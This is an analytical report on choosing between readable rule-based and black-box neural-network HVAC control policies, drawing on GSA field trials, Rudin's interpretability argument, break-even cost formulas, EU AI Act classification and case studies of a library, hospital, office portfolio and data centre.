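The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tests new building technology before adopting it widely. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) evaluates a Nantum AI product at a federal courthouse of about 19,400 square metres in Las Vegas. The National Laboratory of the Rockies took part in the study. The product is only partly a black box, because machine learning predicted peaks in electricity demand but written rules determined the response. Under those rules, the system first cooled the building early, then raised supply air temperatures and lowered duct pressure.

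Whole-building energy use fell by 4.3% compared with 2021, in a building that was already efficient. But the product's readable rules did not prevent discomfort. The duct pressure was at first too low, which reduced airflow and led to complaints that the rooms felt muggy. Complaints about heat and cold also increased. The evaluators report that the pressure problem was solved by the end of the study, but the operators still asked for the software to be disabled.

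In an earlier evaluation of the same technology, GSA used a model to estimate savings of 5% to 11% of whole-building energy because COVID-19 had disrupted the measurements. After the Las Vegas trial, GSA advised allowing up to a year for commissioning and keeping a person involved in decisions, an approach used by a product it had evaluated in *Operator in the Loop Grid-Interactive Efficient Building* (2025).

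*Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings* (Volent and Vangilder) reports on a California pilot that alternated between normal control and an AI product that adjusts the airflow to individual rooms. The estimated annual savings were 39,265 of 108,124 kWh (36%) at a university building and 443 of 5,216 kWh (8%) at a small office. The pilot also added sensors and dampers, so the savings can't all be attributed to the learned policy. The paper also gives a vendor's savings figures of 15% for electricity and 35% for gas at another university building, but warns that nobody has independently verified them.

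### Measured results or readable rules

There is a good argument for judging a policy by its results. An owner wants low energy use and comfortable rooms, and a trial measures both in the actual building, with its real sensors, valves and occupants, which reading the rules cannot do. Electricity use rose at the small Minnesota library even though its control logic was readable, and in experiments people often approved readable rules that were faulty. With tight bounds and a good fallback, a bad network might cause only a few uncomfortable hours and some wasted energy. Insisting on readable rules could mean giving up savings every day to avoid faults that the fallback would have handled.

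This argument works only if serious problems show up in the measurements early enough for someone to act. Rare conditions are one reason they might not. In a three-month trial with alternating days, the network runs for about 45 days. If some dangerous combination of conditions occurs on one day in 200, the chance that the network meets it during the trial is only

$$1 - 0.995^{45} \approx 20\%$$

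An engineer can look up what readable rules would do on an unusual day. To find out what a network would do, the engineer has to think of the combination of readings first, then enter it into a copy of the network. Handing control back in extreme weather helps, but it would not cover cases such as a crowded meeting on a mild public holiday.

Good average results can also hide a basic error. Early models in the trials by Luo and colleagues predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the commands, because the old sequence had rarely varied them. The researchers found the error by checking the models against relationships that engineers expected, such as higher energy use when too many chillers run at low load. They made these checks the main test for installing a new model. They also retrained the networks every day. An owner who relies on measured results has to keep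 measuring after each update.

Other harms develop slowly. Mold may take a season to appear, and a valve that moves too often may fail years early. A trial that switches controllers on alternating days can't show which one caused the wear, because both use the same valve. The owner can track humidity, valve movements and equipment starts for each controller, which gives an earlier warning but does not measure the damage.

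A policy can also mask a fault and then cause trouble when someone corrects it. In one of the cooling plants, a chiller's sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The network learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C to get 7.2 °C in the pipe, the warmest allowed. This saved energy, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would have made the water too warm until the network adjusted or the fallback took over.

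Dependence on the vendor is a separate risk. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024), in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, point out that savings can disappear when a network connection fails or a frustrated operator turns the system off. They also report that, to their knowledge, two large vendors have left the field, with Siemens ending its work on predictive control for commercial HVAC around 2016 and Johnson Controls dissolving its team around 2019. A fallback keeps the building running in such cases, but the owner loses the savings.

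The owner may be able to keep some of the savings by learning from the policy while it runs. Henze and colleagues describe a trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which predictive control cut the energy use of rooftop air handlers by about 40% over 31 days of mild weather. The laboratory's engineers then programmed simple reset schedules that kept much of the saving.

Operators may also lose the skill to run the plant without the network. None of these deployments measured this, so the concern rests on judgment. Some evidence points the other way, since Google's operators told Gamble and Gao that an earlier version, which only made recommendations, had taught them better practices. But a fallback that nobody has used for a year may have outdated schedules and forgotten overrides. Running it one day in every 14 would test it regularly, keep the operators in practice, and provide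 a continuing measure of the network's savings. If the network saves €4,000 a year, this would cost the owner about €290 a year.

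## Decide whether to require a readable policy

Limits and a fallback make a black-box policy safer, and readable rules may cost some of its savings. Which is better depends on the building, and an owner can settle most cases by asking seven questions in this order:

1. Does a code prescribe the logic? If it does, as on California's prescriptive path, the owner has no choice about the functions that the code covers. The remaining questions then apply only to the other functions, such as the chilled water setpoint.
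2. Can a failure hurt people or damage equipment before anyone notices? Any function that can fail this way needs a readable policy, however much a network would save.
3. How large is the measured performance gap? The gap is the difference in energy use, at equal comfort, between the black-box policy and the best readable policy available for the same plant.
4. Who will maintain the system, and can they read the policy? The owner can test this by giving the operator the rules and a day of trends, then asking which rule produced each of three commands.
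5. How often do the plant and its use change? Frequent changes favor readable rules, because editing a rule is quicker than retraining a network.
6. Can the operator switch the policy off without harm? A network should not run a plant that has no tested fallback.
7. How many similar sites share the cost of an audit? The California Energy Commission, for example, certifies a manufacturer's control library once for all the buildings that use it.

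A code requirement, a hidden danger or the lack of a fallback can be enough on its own to settle whether to require a readable policy. The owner can weigh the other answers in monetary terms.

An owner might require readable rules for some functions of a plant, such as freeze protection and minimum ventilation, but let a neural network choose the supply air temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that the commissioning and constraints a learned controller needs depend on where it connects to the plant, for example whether it tunes a feedback loop, replaces one or chooses setpoints. They conclude that the place of RL in HVAC control "must be argued rather than assumed", which leaves the developer to justify using it for each function.

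### A break-even calculation

Suppose a black-box policy uses 3% less energy than the best readable policy, which is about the gap between the agent and the extracted rules in Turin. Suppose also that readable rules let an engineer find one kind of fault six months sooner, and that the fault wastes 10% of the HVAC energy bill until someone fixes it. With the black-box policy, the six-month delay then costs 5% of a year's bill. If such a fault occurs every 20 months (0.6 a year), the two policies cost the same.

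If the only readable alternative is Guideline 36, the gap in Turin is 18%, and it takes 3.6 faults a year to break even.

Audits and commissioning also cost money. Let $B$ be the annual HVAC bill, $g$ the performance gap, $w$ the share of the bill that a fault wastes, and $t$ the number of years by which readability shortens its detection. Let $C$ be the yearly cost of auditing and commissioning the readable rules, minus what the owner would otherwise spend on limits, fallback and tests for the network. The break-even number of faults a year is

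$$n = \frac{gB + C}{w\,t\,B}$$

Take the office with a €40,000 bill, and assume that the readable rules need four more days of an engineer's time than the network does, at €800 a day, once every four years. That makes $C$ €800 a year, and

$$n = \frac{1200 + 800}{0.10 \times 0.5 \times 40{,}000} = 1.0$$

With the 18% gap, $n$ is 4.0. The two gaps come from one simulated July, and the other inputs are assumptions. The table changes one input at a time.

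| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Break-even faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by which detection is sooner | 6 months | 12 months to 1 month | 0.5 to 6.0 |
| Performance gap | 3% | 1% to 18% | 0.6 to 4.0 |
| Annual HVAC bill | €40,000 | €400,000 to €10,000 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Energy that a fault wastes | 10% | 20% to 5% | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Extra cost of audit and commissioning | €800 a year | €0 to €2,400 a year | 0.6 to 1.8 |

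The decision depends most on how much sooner someone would find a fault if the policy were readable. This factor also has the least evidence, because none of the fault studies compared detection times under readable and unreadable policies.

The faults that matter for this comparison are mainly errors in the control logic and cases where people can't tell whether the policy or the equipment is to blame. An ordinary office may well have fewer than one of these a year. The number of faults that FDD software reports is the wrong figure to compare with these results, because the software can find most of those faults under either kind of policy.

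An audit can remove a bad rule before installation, in which case $t$ is the whole time the fault would have gone unnoticed, and the break-even number falls. But people often miss faults in rules they can read, and if an engineer finds only half of them, the break-even number doubles.

Based on energy costs alone, readable rules are therefore a reasonable choice when the gap is about 3% but hard to justify when it is 18%. The calculation leaves out injuries and damaged equipment, so the question about hidden danger comes before the one about the gap.

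### Rudin's argument, applied to control

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in a well-known paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of building a black box and explaining it afterward.

Much of the case for requiring a readable policy depends on accuracy. Rudin writes that when the data are structured and each input has a natural meaning, complex models often predict no better than simple ones. For example, in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance improved more when the researchers interpreted the results, found errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessed it. Their most accurate models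 were simple ones with meaningful inputs.

HVAC data fit this description fairly well, since any engineer can interpret a damper position or a room temperature. The Turin engineers could do much the same by reading the extracted rules, asking why humidity was not an input and rerunning the simulation.

Rudin also points out that complicated models give people more chances to enter something wrong. COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of the entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 is

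$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

A contractor who connects 1% of points wrongly would have a 22% chance of making at least one error with the Turin network's 25 inputs, but only a 5% chance with the five readings that the seven water rules use.

Rudin also points out that people may have to account for information a model lacks. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to adjust for it without knowing by how much. If a network controls a building, the operator has a similar problem on hearing that 200 guests are coming at four o'clock. An operator with the Turin water rules can at least see that none of them uses the number of people.

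However, Rudin's evidence comes mostly from prediction, while a controller's small errors can build up over many decisions. The performance loss from using a simple policy was small in Turin but much larger for cooling in the 27-room field study. So Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable holds for HVAC, but an owner can't assume that a particular building will avoid one.

The stakes also differ. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which also opposes black boxes for high-stakes decisions, describes these as decisions where even one false positive or false negative could be too many. A supply air setpoint that is 1 °C too high for an hour does not fit that description. The operator can measure the effects and correct the setpoint, whereas someone wrongly denied parole cannot get the time back. Freeze protection and the pressure in an isolation room are closer to the decisions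 Rudin has in mind.

Even when the stakes are high, readable rules protect people only if someone finds the faults in them, and readers may miss some that a computer check would find. For a dangerous function, the owner therefore needs both readable rules and computer checks of every requirement that an engineer can state exactly.

For functions with lower stakes, Rudin's argument supports a more modest condition, in which an owner can require every bidder to submit its best readable policy along with the network, and measured results for both. Distillation adds little work, and the condition would make bidders attempt an interpretable model, which most people who use machine learning never do, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. Rudin accepts using black boxes in this way to find out what level of performance is possible.

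### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places demanding requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that chooses setpoints to save energy will usually be an optimiser, so whether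 it qualifies depends on what could happen if it fails.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) read the infrastructure category narrowly. The AI has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, and its user has to be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive. "Heating" here means district heating or cooling, so an office boiler is not included. The draft gives these examples:

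| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| District heating or cooling | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Gas | None given | Software that predicts pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Water | AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system | None given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Grid optimisation that forecasts demand, with core safety functions handled separately |
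| Cloud and data centres | Fire alarm control | Software that predicts network load |

Under the draft guidelines, companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Hard limits and an independent fallback may therefore keep a learned controller at a district cooling plant out of the high-risk category, as well as making it safer. But the guidelines are not final, and the Commission published them before the July amendment. In their examples, some anomaly detection for electricity grids is high-risk and some is not, and the difference is vague, so a plant operator should not rely on the examples alone.

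A controller can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU product laws. Such products could include some HVAC equipment, but a setpoint optimiser would still have to meet the definition of a safety component.

The EU's transparency rules do not require a readable policy, even for high-risk systems. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where relevant, logs. *Recital 72*, which explains the aim of these rules, goes a little further and says users should be able to understand how the system works. A well-documented network with limits and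 logs might satisfy Article 13 even if an engineer could not trace a command to a rule or change that rule.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes the critical infrastructure category from this right. Writing a policy as rules probably doesn't exempt it from the Act, since the amended Act's list of AI types for assessment bodies includes expert and knowledge-based systems alongside machine learning.

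The high-risk requirements take effect on December 2, 2027 for critical infrastructure and on August 2, 2028 for products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An owner whose vendor retrains a network every few months should ask whether the vendor regards retraining as a significant change.

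The AI Act therefore leaves the choice of policy for an ordinary office to its owner. The following four cases use assumed bills, gaps and fault rates.

### A small library without an engineer

Suppose the library spends €10,000 a year on HVAC. A network that cut this by 10% compared with a standard sequence would save €1,000 a year, which pays for little more than one day of an engineer's time. The owner would also have to pay for limits, a fallback and a trial, and probably a vendor's fee. If the network saved 3% more than readable rules, the extra saving would be €300 a year.

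The library should therefore require a policy that is both readable and familiar. A standard sequence suits it best, perhaps with a learning program that tunes the parameters within fixed ranges. A custom set of distilled rules would be readable in principle, but a contractor called to fix the heating would have to learn them first.

Nobody at the library can read even the standard sequence, so a readable policy helps only if the owner also pays someone who can read it. Otherwise the result could be the same as at the small Minnesota library. This owner would probably benefit more from paying for an independent commissioning agent and a second visit in winter than from any learned policy.

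### A hospital or laboratory with pressure-controlled rooms

An isolation room for an infectious patient must stay at a lower pressure than the corridor, so that air leaks in rather than out. Suppose fans extract 0.30 m³/s from the room and the air handler supplies 0.25 m³/s. The other 0.05 m³/s comes in from the corridor. If a policy raises the supply to 0.32 m³/s without changing the extraction, air flows out of the room and may carry the infection with it. Without a pressure alarm, nobody would notice, because the room feels the same.

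The hospital should require readable, computer-checked rules for room pressure, minimum ventilation and the response to a failed fan or sensor, regardless of the energy saving, because mistakes in these functions could create hidden danger. Each room also needs an alarm that works independently of the policy.

A network could still control setpoints elsewhere in the plant, but some of them affect pressure indirectly. For example, VAV boxes deliver more air when the supply air is warmer. If the extraction fans don't remove the extra air, the pressure can reverse even though the network never commanded an airflow. The commissioning agent should hold the setpoint at each end of its permitted range and measure the pressure in every controlled room. If any room fails to hold its required pressure, the network should not control that setpoint.

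It is safer to start with the chilled water temperature and to set an upper limit on it that keeps the air dry enough. Only the safety functions then have a readable policy.

### An office portfolio run by a vendor

Suppose a company owns 40 similar offices, each with a €40,000 HVAC bill, and a vendor offers to run them all with a network. Assume that three of the four extra days for readable rules go into auditing the rules and one into testing on site. The company needs the audit only once for all 40 offices, so the extra work averages about 1.1 days per office, or €215 a year. With a 3% gap, the break-even number falls from 1.0 to 0.7 faults per office per year.

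If the company expects readability to reveal one 10% fault per office per year six months sooner, that is worth €2,000. Subtracting the €215 leaves €1,785, or about 4.5% of the bill. The company should require readable rules if the measured gap is below 4.5% and consider the network if it is above. It could estimate the gap with a trial in a few of the offices, although a gap this small takes months to measure.

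Sharing an audit also has a drawback, because a fault that the auditor misses will affect all 40 offices. The company should install any policy in two or three of them first.

The vendor may resist handing over rules, since a customer who has them in its own BAS can cancel the subscription. Rudin sees profit as a major obstacle to interpretable models. She reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, but nobody has an obvious way to make money from them.

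If the gap is large enough to justify the network, the company can still use the contract to require the vendor to deliver a distilled rule set every year, with measured results. The company would run these rules in one office, so that if the vendor went out of business, the other 39 could switch to rules that the company's engineers had already tested. At a gap of 18%, the network saves €7,200 more per office per year than the readable alternative, which leaves ample money for this.

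### A data centre with its own control engineers

A data centre's cooling bill might be €4 million a year, so a 3% gap between the readable rules and the network is worth €120,000 a year, and a few days of auditing hardly affect the calculation. Because the engineers monitor energy use continuously, readable rules might help them find a fault only two weeks sooner. A fault that wastes 10% would cost about €15,000 in those two weeks, so there would have to be about eight such faults a year for the readable rules to break even. Unless the network's logic is unusually bad, it is the better choice for routine setpoints.

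The case against the network is stronger in an emergency because servers can overheat within minutes if cooling stops, which is too little time to study the network's behavior. The operator should require readable rules for power failures, chiller restarts and leaks, and let those rules override the network. The same rules can serve as the network's regularly tested fallback.

If this data centre were in the EU and the member state had designated its operator as critical, an AI system that controlled the emergency cooling could be a high-risk safety component. If rules independent of the network handled emergencies, it would be easier to argue that the network only optimises and is not a safety component.

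Even capable engineers may prefer readable code to a network, as Google's did when they chose it over deep RL for assigning jobs in the company's data centers. If a distilled policy or a short program comes within, say, 0.3% of the network here, the network's advantage is only €12,000 a year, less than the value of finding a single fault two weeks sooner.
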